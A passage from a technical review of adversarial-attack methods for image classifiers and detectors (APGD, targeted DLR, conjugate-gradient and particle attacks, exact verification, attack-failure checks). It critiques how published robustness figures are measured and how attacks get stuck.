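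| ME-Net, ordinary training | 40.8% | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% |

ME-Net removes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Croce and Hein did not run the same attacks without averaging, so the table doesn't show how much the averaging contributed.

Cross-entropy was the better of the two losses on all three models, unlike on most deterministic networks. An altered image that barely crosses the decision boundary may fool a randomised model on one run but not the next. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first error, which makes the error more likely to persist across runs. FAB looks for the smallest successful change and stops close to the boundary, so the errors it finds are less likely to persist.

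Randomness makes line search unreliable because the step with the highest measured loss may rank first only by chance. If five trial steps are equally good and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the highest measured loss will be about 1.2 above the true loss on average. The attack can reduce this error by averaging the loss at each trial point, but five trials with 20 runs each would take 100 forward passes per iteration. Croce and Hein made a similar change to Square Attack, which then accepted a change only if it improved the average loss over 20 passes.

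Momentum has an advantage when gradients are noisy, because it averages gradients from successive iterations without computing extra ones. If an attack accumulates gradients before taking the sign, as MI-FGSM does, a μ of 0.9 eventually reduces independent noise about as much as averaging 19 gradients. But those gradients come from different points, so the average may be out of date if the attack is moving quickly. APGD's momentum is too weak to reduce noise much, and Croce and Hein did not test whether stronger momentum could replace some of the 20 gradient computations per step.

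## When the attack sits at a local maximum

An attack can follow accurate gradients and converge, yet miss an adversarial example. This happens when it reaches a local maximum where the model still labels the image correctly.

Better convergence can make this failure more likely. In the one-pixel example, halving the step stopped PGD from cycling but left it on the smaller of two peaks. A long fixed step keeps the attack moving around a peak, so it may cross a dip by chance. APGD gradually becomes less likely to do this, because whenever it halves its step it also returns to the best point so far. If that point is on the wrong peak, the rest of the run only moves the attack closer to the top of that peak, and the attack still fails.

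Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, argue that attacks face many local optima. They ran a local search on each image with many random seeds and got different perturbations with different losses. But their search changes randomly chosen pixels one at a time until the label changes, then shrinks each change. Even on a linear classifier, different seeds would choose different pixels and stop at different points, so the varied results are weak evidence of many local optima. Exact solvers provide better evidence because they find adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed even when started from hundreds of points.

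### What restarts can and cannot find

Suppose a run from a random point within the budget succeeds on a particular image with probability p. After n independent starts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give p a geometric meaning. The basin of attraction of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which PGD reaches it, and p is the share of the permitted region that such basins cover. A few restarts are enough if p is large, but not if it is small:

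| Success per start (p) | 5 starts | 10 starts | 100 starts | Starts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.997% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

A long series of failures therefore puts only a loose upper limit on p. If p is 3% for an image, there is still about a 5% chance that all 100 starts fail.

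The value of p also varies between images, so an evaluation can seem finished too early. Suppose a test set contains 100 vulnerable images, of which 80 have p = 90% and 20 have p = 0.1%. The expected number of broken images is 72 after one start, 80.1 after five and 80.2 after ten. Measured robust accuracy seems to have settled, but the attack still misses about a fifth of the vulnerable images. Even 100 starts would break only about 82.

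The formula requires independent starts. If the model and the attack are deterministic, two runs from the clean image are identical. Li's warm restarts are not independent either, because each cycle starts where the last one ended. If that point is a local maximum with high loss where the attack still fails, the next cycle has to lower the loss before it can reach a different maximum.

Independent starts can also explore much the same region. APGD's first step has length 2ε, which sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one of its limits. If the gradients at two random starting points have the same signs, both runs reach the same corner of the budget after one step. After that, they differ only because the momentum term still depends on the starting point. A smaller first step would preserve more of the difference between the starts, but each run would explore less of the budget.

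With enough computation, restarts can match a varied set of attacks on some models. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the lowest published robust accuracy had been 52.81%, from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the same network and measured 52.84%. But the restarts took 36,000 iterations per image, while AutoAttack uses 1,000 iterations of APGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 queries of Square Attack.

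### Aiming at each wrong class in turn

A targeted attack tries to make the model predict a particular wrong class t. With the margin loss, it maximises z(t) − z(y), where y is the correct class. An untargeted attack may move towards the wrong class that currently ranks highest and get stuck before reaching its boundary, even though it could reach another class's boundary in a different direction. In the linear example from Antoniou and colleagues, an attack aimed at class 3 would succeed where the untargeted margin attack gets stuck.

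The DLR loss needs a new denominator for this purpose. Suppose the correct class ranks first and the target ranks third. The original loss would then be −(z₁ − z₃)/(z₁ − z₃), which is always −1 and has no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore use

targeted DLR = −( z(y) − z(t) ) / ( z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2 )

where z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. With logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a correct first class and the third class as the target, the loss is −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and it changes as the logits do.

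They compared APGD on ordinary DLR, with five random starts, against APGD on targeted DLR, with one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The table shows robust accuracy on some of the models:

| Model | Untargeted | Targeted | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 60.64% | 59.54% | −1.10 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 46.03% | 44.28% | −1.75 |
| MMA (margin-maximising training), CIFAR-10 | 50.26% | 41.74% | −8.52 |
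| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 48.96% | 37.29% | −11.67 |
| Engstrom2019, ImageNet | 32.0% | 27.7% | −4.3 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.75% | 90.57% | +0.82 |

The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of the 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the 27 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget, it lowered robust accuracy by a median of 2.61 points more than the other attack. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, because its nine runs of 100 iterations take almost twice the computation of the other attack's five. But more starts alone would probably not make up the difference, since they typically gained far less than 2.61 points with cross-entropy on ordinary CIFAR-10 models.

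The 11.67-point gain on feature scattering probably has more than one cause, because that network also has strongly imbalanced gradients. Carmon2019 is a better test of whether the attack was heading for the wrong class, and the gain there is about a tenth as large.

The untargeted attack was stronger on six of the nine MNIST networks. The starting point may matter more there, as the cross-entropy results also suggested, and the targeted attack had only one start per class.

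The computation needed to target every wrong class grows with the number of classes. Nine targets cover all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100 and nine of 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein target the wrong classes with the highest logits at the clean image, so the attack never tries the lower-ranked ones. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's combination of cross-entropy and DLR performed nearly as well as the targeted attack in much less time, which suggests that an attack can get much of the benefit of targeting by choosing a good class early.

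### Conjugate-gradient attacks

Changing the search direction can also take an attack to a different class. The conjugate gradient method is a classical way to solve linear equations and optimise smooth functions. On a strictly concave quadratic with n variables, it reaches the maximum in at most n steps if an exact line search chooses each step. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues adapted it for attacks in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*. Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), combines the current gradient gₖ with the previous search direction sₖ₋₁:

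yₖ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ

βₖ = −⟨gₖ, yₖ⟩ / ⟨sₖ₋₁, yₖ⟩

sₖ = gₖ + βₖsₖ₋₁

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(sₖ) )

ACG's first direction is the gradient itself, and ACG sets β to zero if the formula would divide by zero. The update resembles momentum with the sign taken last, but ACG recalculates β at each iteration from the change in the gradient, and β may be negative. ACG uses APGD's rule for the step size η because a line search would need extra forward passes. The classical guarantee doesn't apply to ACG because it takes sign steps and doesn't use a line search.

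For example, suppose the previous gradient and direction were both (4, 2) and the new gradient is (−4, −1). Then y is (8, 3), β is 35/38 or about 0.92, and the new direction is about (−0.3, 0.8). PGD would lower both pixels, but ACG lowers the first and raises the second, even though the second pixel's current gradient is negative. Such moves can reduce the loss, but they take the attack to points PGD would not visit.

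Yamamura and colleagues measure this spread with a Diversity Index. They take the last ten iterates, link any two within a distance θ of each other, and compute the clustering coefficient C, the share of linked triples in which all three points are linked to one another. The index is the average of 1 − C over all values of θ from zero to the diameter of the permitted region. Ten iterates from a two-point cycle form two tight clusters and score zero, while widely scattered iterates score higher. In their tests, ACG had a higher index than APGD, especially while the steps were long.

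They compared the attacks on 64 RobustBench models, using the margin loss and runs of 100 iterations. With five starts each, ACG broke more images on 63 of the 64, typically by about 0.4 percentage points. On roughly three quarters of the models, one ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs. An iteration takes about the same time in both attacks. The table converts some of their results to robust accuracy and adds Croce and Hein's figures for targeted APGD:

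| CIFAR-10 model | APGD, 1 run | ACG, 1 run | APGD, 5 runs | ACG, 5 runs | Targeted APGD, 9 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019 | 60.62% | 60.32% | 60.41% | 59.97% | 59.54% |
| Engstrom2019 | 52.31% | 51.57% | 51.92% | 50.75% | 49.32% |
| Wong2020 | 45.98% | 45.25% | 45.74% | 44.56% | 43.22% |
| MMA | 51.27% | 46.60% | 50.33% | 44.23% | 41.74% |

ACG's largest gain over APGD was 6.10 points, on the MMA model. Much of the improvement seems to come from changing the class under attack. On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring wrong class changed during the run for 42.47% of images with ACG, but only 1.36% with APGD. For 96.14% of the images that only ACG broke, the two attacks ended up on different classes. APGD had evidently been climbing towards a poorly chosen class on these images. The targeted attack addresses this problem directly, and it was stronger than ACG on all four models in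 the table, though it used 900 iterations to ACG's 500.

Yamamura and colleagues also switched between the two kinds of direction partway through a run on the MMA model. Using conjugate directions only while the step was 2ε, then ordinary gradients, gave the full improvement. Starting with ordinary gradients and switching to conjugate directions once the step had shrunk to ε gave only about a fifth of it. The early search usually determines which local maximum the attack climbs toward.

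Besides using conjugate directions, ACG drops APGD's momentum term. That term shortens APGD's early jumps, so part of ACG's advantage could come from taking full steps rather than from conjugate directions.

A later version, ReACG, rescales the search direction when β becomes very large. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that the average size of β was below 10 in several iterations but reached about 500 in others. With β = 500, the new gradient affects a pixel's move only if its entry for that pixel is more than 500 times as large as the previous direction's entry. Almost every pixel therefore keeps its old direction, or reverses it if β is negative. ReACG also replaces APGD's checkpoints with ones chosen by multi-objective optimisation.

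### Searching without gradients

A search that compares losses at distant points can find a higher peak even if no uphill path leads there. Square Attack starts from random vertical stripes, and each patch it then tries can move many pixels from one perturbation limit to the other. Steps this large can cross a dip in the loss that would stop a gradient attack. Square Attack accepts only patches that increase the loss, so it can still get stuck, but only at a point where no patch it is likely to try would increase the loss.

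On the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, one run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries left a robust accuracy of 88.56%. One run of APGD on cross-entropy left 90.57%, as did nine runs of targeted APGD. Square Attack succeeded on 201 more of the 10,000 images than either APGD attack. The AutoAttack ensemble left 88.50%, so its three gradient-based attacks together added only six images to Square Attack's total.

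More computation lowers the figure slowly. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) lists 88.25% for Square Attack with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. With this setup, Square Attack uses 200 times as many queries as it does in AutoAttack and succeeds on 31 more images.

Their own attack moves a group of points, called particles, through the permitted region. At each iteration it computes a weighted average of their positions, in which a particle x has the weight

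w = exp( a · L(x) )

where a controls how strongly the average favours high losses. With a = 2, a particle with a loss of 3 has about 55 times the weight of one with a loss of 1. Every particle then moves towards the average and receives random noise in proportion to its distance from it. The particles search widely while they are far apart and settle as they come together. Mathematicians have proved that such methods converge to a global optimum under certain conditions, but many of these proofs describe the limit of infinitely many particles. Roith and colleagues normally used 50.

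On the same MNIST network, their attack left a robust accuracy of 88.53%, compared with 89.62% for the PGD result they list. It used up to a million queries per image over five runs. With a million passes, counting forward and backward passes separately, PGD could run for 100 iterations from each of 5,000 starting points, so the comparison doesn't show that the particles search more efficiently. The strongest attack they list uses gradients and left 88.0%.

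The particle method also did worse on harder tasks. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an undefended ImageNet network, it failed on 3.5% of images within 100,000 queries, while a simpler method that estimates gradients from random samples failed on 1.7%. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 pixel values, compared with 784 for MNIST, so 50 particles have far more space to cover.

### Checking attacks against exact answers

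None of these searches can prove that an image is robust, but an exact method can do so for networks built from ReLU units and linear layers. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the logits are linear functions of the image, so a standard solver can find the best perturbation for a chosen wrong class exactly, as a linear programme. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can be as high as 2ᴺ for N units. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) uses this structure in an attack that optimises directly on the linear regions.

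Mixed-integer programming searches all the patterns systematically. Tjeng and colleagues describe each ReLU with input u and output v by a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

v ≥ u, v ≥ 0, v ≤ u − l(1 − a), v ≤ h·a

The known lower and upper limits on u are l and h, with l below zero and h above it. The constraints force v = u when a is 1 and v = 0 when a is 0. The solver searches for a permitted image on which a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct class. If it runs to completion, it either finds such an image or proves that none exists.

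Most ReLUs don't need such a variable, because their state can't change within the budget. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 per image could switch. This made exact answers possible for all 10,000 test images in about ten hours on eight processor cores. The table compares the results with PGD on five MNIST networks. The first four share one architecture, each trained for its own budget with a method that makes proofs easier, and the last is a small network with adversarial training:

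| Network and budget | Robust accuracy, PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable training, ε = 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 27 of 249 (11%) |
| Provable training, ε = 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 114 of 645 (18%) |
| Provable training, ε = 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 309 of 1,439 (21%) |
| Provable training, ε = 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 976 of 2,285 (43%) |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 71 of 572 (12%) |

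PGD missed a larger share at larger budgets. It also missed more images whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget, presumably because the basins there are small. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the budget, so that it appears robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

Tjeng and colleagues attribute these misses to the basins of attraction of local maxima, but some may occur because PGD with a fixed step cycles beside an adversarial example without reaching it. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run a well-converged attack from the same starting points.

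Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, later tested stronger attacks on two of the earlier study's CIFAR-10 networks. They combined AutoAttack with two targeted PGD attacks, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps. On the smaller network, with a budget of 2/255, the combination broke 1,071 images, compared with 909 for PGD in the earlier study, and a verifier proved that all the other correctly classified images were robust. On the larger network, a ResNet with a budget of 8/255, it broke 463 images, compared with 359 for PGD, and left one undecided. The combination therefore broke every vulnerable image on the first network and missed at most one on the second. But both networks were trained to make proofs easy, which may also make them easier to attack thoroughly.

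Networks with ordinary adversarial training are harder to settle. Zhang and colleagues tested six of them, two for MNIST with ε = 0.3 and four for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. On these, 3,200 images survived all the standard attacks, and the verifier couldn't prove them robust either. They then tried further attacks on these undecided images, including MI-FGSM, Square Attack with more queries than usual, a mixed-integer solver and their own method, BaB-Attack:

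| Network | Proved robust | Robust accuracy, standard attacks | Undecided images | MI-FGSM | Square | Mixed-integer solver | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 81.71% | 82.18% | 47 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 67.46% | 73.62% | 616 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 47.48% | 48.99% | 151 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 49.65% | 52.30% | 265 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 44.35% | 53.49% | 914 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
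| CIFAR-10 F | 9.00% | 21.07% | 1,207 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 26 |

The last four columns count broken images. MI-FGSM, which uses momentum, broke none of the 3,200, but it ran for well under a second per image, while the exact methods ran for minutes. BaB-Attack broke 88, so some images that survived 1,000 restarts and AutoAttack still had adversarial examples. On network A, the proofs show that the standard attacks missed at most 47 out of 1,623 images. On network F, true robust accuracy could be from 9% to about 21%.

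BaB-Attack uses branch and bound, which fixes the states of a few ReLUs at a time. For each set of fixed states, the verifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead. If that bound is positive, no image that produces those states can be adversarial, so the attack discards the whole branch. Otherwise, it searches deeper in the most promising branches and passes the reduced problems to a mixed-integer solver.

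A second search starts from near misses, points where PGD almost succeeded. It fixes the ReLUs whose states mostly agree across the near misses and lets the solver choose the states of the others. On network B, the first search alone found adversarial examples for 6 of the 616 undecided images, and adding the second raised the total to 31. Zhang and colleagues found that restarting PGD from the near misses didn't help, because earlier attacks had already optimised them. This is fairly direct evidence of local maxima, since gradient steps could not improve these points but changing a limited set of ReLU states led from some of them to an adversarial example.

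Zhang reports in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that the verifier α,β-CROWN now includes the attack. Its developers intended it for networks that verifiers can nearly handle, and in 2022 they considered large vision models out of reach. The number of ReLUs doesn't reliably predict which networks a verifier can handle. Tjeng and colleagues' solver handled a ResNet with 107,496 ReLUs in about 15 seconds per image, but that network labels only 27% of clean images correctly. On two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, the solver took 3.5 seconds per image after provable training and 136 seconds after adversarial training, because more than four times as many ReLUs could switch between active and inactive. For the often-attacked MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, Roith and colleagues' September 2026 comparison still includes only attacks, so its lowest figure,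 88.0%, is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy.

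## What this means for reported robustness figures

Researchers mostly use robust accuracy to compare models. Since each figure is an upper bound, a comparison is fair only if the bounds are about equally loose. An attack that gets stuck more often on one model than on another can rank the two in the wrong order.

### A ranking that depends on the attack

Wang and colleagues, whose paper introduced LM-PGD, compared GAIRAT with seven other ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their own method, MAIL, weights each training image by its probabilistic margin instead of its step count. MAIL-AT adds these weights to standard adversarial training. MAIL-TRADES adds them to TRADES, a variant that also trains the network to give similar predictions for the clean and the altered image. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs. APGD maximises cross-entropy here, and CW is an attack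 that uses the margin loss:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 100 iterations | APGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 47.70% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 50.95% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 53.20% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.37% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.92% | 52.89% | 50.60% |

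Under PGD, GAIRAT leads standard adversarial training by 5.90 percentage points. APGD narrows the lead to 3.25 points because it lowers GAIRAT's figure by 3.86 points and that of standard adversarial training by only 1.21. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT is 11.55 points behind and ranks last of the eight methods, down from second under PGD.

Momentum and a better step rule therefore corrected part of the error but still ranked GAIRAT above standard training. Changing the loss was enough to reverse that order. CW is a weaker attack than PGD on the standard network, but on GAIRAT it lowers robust accuracy by about 15 points more than PGD does. An evaluator who ran both attacks and kept the lower figure for each model would get 48.91% for standard training and 39.86% for GAIRAT. AutoAttack is still needed to measure the size of the gap, since it lowers GAIRAT's figure by another 6.5 points.

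MAIL-AT has a milder form of the same problem. It ranks first under PGD, 6.34 points ahead of standard training, but is 0.68 points behind standard training under AutoAttack. That deficit is only slightly larger than the 0.53-point standard deviation across the five runs of standard training. The deficit is clearer on a larger network, where MAIL-AT reaches 47.10% and standard training 48.46%. MAIL-TRADES, which Wang and colleagues recommend as the default, stays ahead of TRADES under all four attacks, although its lead under AutoAttack is only 0.50 points on the larger network.

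A weak attack can also hide a real improvement. In a separate comparison, replacing GAIRAT's step counts with margins raised robust accuracy by about 1 point under PGD and by about 8 points under AutoAttack. (That comparison gives GAIRAT 36.32% under AutoAttack instead of 33.35%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

### Errors in an average and errors about one image

A robustness figure can be nearly right even if the attack missed many vulnerable images. On the most accurate of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly, PGD overstated robust accuracy by only 0.27 points, but it missed 11% of the vulnerable images. That error rarely changes a ranking. The missed images matter more to someone who uses the result for each image separately, such as to weight training data or decide whether a particular input is safe.

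GAIRAT relies on results for single images, and the step count is very weak evidence about any one image. Suppose PGD starts at the clean image and takes steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. After k steps, no pixel has moved by more than 2k/255, so a success at step k proves that an adversarial example lies within that distance. From the fourth step on, this bound is no better than the budget. Successes at steps 4 and 7 therefore prove the same thing, yet GAIRAT's formula with λ = 0 gives these images weights of 0.88 and 0.02. If PGD starts from random noise, even a success at the first step proves only that an adversarial example lies within the budget.

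A step count also doesn't give a lower bound on the margin, because a much closer adversarial example may lie in a direction that PGD didn't take. When Wang and colleagues grouped training images by step count, the typical margin was almost the same for counts of 7 and 9, and margins varied widely within each group.

Searching for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds, as FAB and AttackBench do, gives a better estimate of the distance. The estimate is still an upper bound, and only exact verification can give a lower bound.

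### Checks for a stuck attack

Some failures leave traces that an evaluator can look for. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six of them into automatic tests:

- Unavailable gradient: the gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error.
- Unstable loss: at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the image, the loss differs from its value at the image by 10% or more on average.
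- Silent success: the attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that the model labels correctly.
- Incomplete optimisation: the best loss is still rising when the run ends.
- Transfer failure: the altered image fools the simplified model that the attack used, but not the real one.
- Failure without a budget: the attack fails even if it may change the image by any amount.

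The test for incomplete optimisation divides the gain in the best loss over the last ten iterations by the gain over the whole run, and gives a warning if the ratio is 1% or more. If the best loss rises from 0.5 to 2.5 during a run, and from 2.4 to 2.5 in the last ten iterations, the ratio is 0.1/2, or 5%, so the attack needs more iterations or a different step size.

Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a software fault, in the PGD code of Torchattacks and of the three libraries that Doldo and colleagues named. They also found a related fault in AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails. This makes it misleading to run AutoAttack on one model and test the results on another.

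They applied the tests to seven defences, six of which had published evaluations that later work had shown to be wrong, and then fixed the problems that the tests revealed. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images per defence:

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
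| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Running PGD for 100 iterations instead of 10 reduced the diverse ensemble's robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. The original attacks on the detector and on neural rejection also stopped too early, and they used the raw gradient, which was so small that the image barely changed. With a suitable loss, APGD solved all three problems on its own, because it takes sign steps and adjusts their size.

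APGD performed much worse when the gradient was the problem. On k-winners-take-all, Pintor and colleagues had to average gradients over 2,000 nearby points at each step. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so APGD could only attack the network without the compression, and the results might not transfer. Defensive distillation trains a network to be so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. APGD failed against it with the cross-entropy loss but succeeded on every image with the DLR loss.

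As a control, they ran PGD on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and no test gave a warning. They point out that the absence of warnings doesn't prove an evaluation correct. In the two-pixel cycle described earlier, for example, none of the six tests would give a warning, even though PGD misses an adversarial example within the budget. The gradients are never zero, the loss is smooth, the best loss is flat by the end of the run, and PGD succeeds once the budget is lifted because it can then climb almost to the peak. Running the attack again with half the step size would find the adversarial example, and the stationarity measure c would show that the run hadn't converged.

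The test without a budget can mislead in both directions. In principle, failing it shows that the attack is faulty, because an attacker with no budget can always turn an image into one from another class. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a budget on six further published defences, and it failed on at least two of the ten images they tried for each. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. One of these models appears to be Carmon2019, for which AutoAttack, targeted APGD and the conjugate-gradient attack all give robust accuracies between 59.5% and 60%. That agreement suggests that failing the test doesn't always mean a large error at 8/255. The four defences with strongly imbalanced gradients passed the test, but PGD overstated their robustness by 20 points or more.

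Since each check misses something, an evaluator needs several:

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curve for each image | The best loss is still rising at the end | Cycles and local maxima, where the curve is flat |
| Size of the gradient | Zero on some images | Gradients that point the wrong way |
| Much larger budget | Some images survive | Imbalanced gradients |
| Several step sizes | Steps of 2ε work better than steps of ε/4 | A peak that the attack reaches with every step size |
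| Random search, such as Square Attack | It breaks images that gradient attacks don't | Adversarial examples too rare for a random search to find |

A loss curve is most useful for one image at a time, because an average over a thousand images can look flat while the loss on some of them is still rising. It also helps to plot the current loss beside the best loss so far, because a cycle can show up as a regular swing in the current loss but is invisible in the best loss.

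RobustBench now automatically marks an entry as potentially flawed if Square Attack leaves a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks. This warning means that the gradient attacks missed adversarial examples. It doesn't necessarily mean that the defence masks its gradients, since Square Attack also beat five runs of APGD on all nine MNIST networks in the 2020 comparison.

### Evaluation practice in 2026

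AutoAttack takes a lot of compute on large networks, and recent papers often shorten it. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) adds a new final layer to networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and reports that it makes them more robust. The evaluation uses APGD with two losses and Square Attack, but leaves out FAB because it posed no threat to these networks. It runs 40 iterations instead of 100, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it uses a fixed quarter of the test images, 2,500 for each dataset.

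Wang estimates that these settings raise robust accuracy by about 0.5 points compared with the leaderboard, and argues that comparisons remain valid because every model faces the same attack. But the same attack can inflate different models' figures by different amounts. In the GAIRAT results, the same PGD attack overstated GAIRAT's robust accuracy by at least 21 points and that of standard training by at least 4. Only the original networks have leaderboard entries, so nobody knows how much a full run of AutoAttack would lower the figures for the modified ones.

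The reported gains on the two CIFAR datasets range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. The smallest is within the error that Wang concedes and amounts to only ten images out of 2,500. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but not precise enough to confirm a gain this small if the models disagree on many of them. For example, if there are 100 images on which only one model withstands the attack, a split of 55 to 45 gives the same 0.4 points and could easily arise by chance.

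Cutting APGD to 40 iterations also changes how it searches. Its step-size schedule shrinks in proportion, so the first checkpoint comes at about iteration 9 instead of 22, and the last few are only two or three iterations apart. This leaves fewer iterations for exploring with long steps and for refining with short ones. Wang justifies the cut by arguing that most vulnerable images break early. That is true of ordinary networks, but even there, good and mediocre attacks differ on the images that break late.

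A short attack can distort conclusions about how a model fails, as well as its robustness figure. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the things in a picture. Their attack lowers the detector's total confidence, which normally makes the boxes disappear. However, under ten iterations of PGD with steps of ε/4, EMS-YOLO, a detector built from units that communicate in pulses, lost only 29% of its boxes but 92% of its accuracy, because nearly all the remaining boxes were wrong. Kang and Baek present this as a new kind of failure that counting boxes would not detect.

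They measure the effect as the percentage loss of accuracy minus the percentage loss of boxes. It shrinks as the attack gets stronger:

| Attack on EMS-YOLO | Accuracy loss minus box loss, in points |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 iterations | 63.0 |
| PGD, 100 iterations | 5.6 |
| APGD, 100 iterations | 0.4 |

Kang and Baek argue that the effect comes from the detector and not from a weak attack. An attacker can choose to stop after ten iterations, so the danger is real in that sense. But APGD removed 89% of the boxes, so the unusual behaviour comes mostly from stopping the attack before it has finished lowering the confidence. Researchers who tested only ten iterations would have reported this behaviour as the way the detector fails.

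They also used only the first 1,000 of 5,000 test images, but checked that the full set gave similar results. That check makes a subset much safer to use. A similar check for iterations would be to run the full-length attack on a few hundred images, for both the new defence and the baseline, and report how much the robustness figure drops.

### Why AutoAttack is a minimum test

Even a full run of AutoAttack uses the same four attacks on every model. A defence may contain a component that defeats all four, and its designers may not notice because a good result gives them little reason to look further. An adaptive attack is designed around how the defence works and targets its weakest part. Pintor and colleagues note that published guidelines alone haven't solved this problem. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences published after the 2019 guidelines from Carlini and colleagues, and found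 that the reported robustness of all 13 was too high.

The attack on JPEG compression in the earlier table is an example of adapting an attack to a defense. Compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attack therefore runs the real compression on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it treats the compression as a step that returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is approximate but still useful, because a compressed image looks much like the original. PGD with this gradient reduced robust accuracy to 1%.

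To the paper's credit, Wang also wrote an attack for the new final layer. That layer compares each image with class averages computed partly from the labels the old final layer predicts. A small change to an image can flip a label and make the averages jump, so gradients give an attack poor directions. Wang's attack therefore uses two smoother substitutes, the network with its old final layer and a version of the new layer that uses probabilities instead of labels. It then tests the altered images on the real model.

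Attacking a substitute model is stronger than attacking the new layer directly, but it depends on the altered images also fooling the real model. If the attack uses AutoAttack's code unchanged, it also has the fault that Pintor and colleagues described, in which the real model receives the original image whenever the attack fails on the substitute, even though the altered image might have fooled it.

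A defence from 2026 shows that a good AutoAttack result and several passed checks can still be wrong. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built a CIFAR-10 network from simulated oscillators that start in random states. They used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which averages each gradient over 20 runs of the network:

| Attack, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy |
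|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, randomised version | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 iterations, five restarts | 76.10% |
| Images that PGD altered to fool a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Two standard checks showed no problem. PGD grew steadily stronger with more iterations, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks. But images designed to fool a different network lowered accuracy by 6 points more than AutoAttack did. Those images were made without taking the oscillators into account, so the gradient attacks on the defence itself had clearly missed adversarial examples.

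Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further, but their headline comparison uses 76.63%, which is 5.34 points above an earlier randomised defence at 71.29%. With the transfer result, the new defence would be slightly below the earlier one. They did not try the same transfer attack on the earlier defence, so we still can't tell which is more robust, but the published evidence doesn't support the claimed lead.

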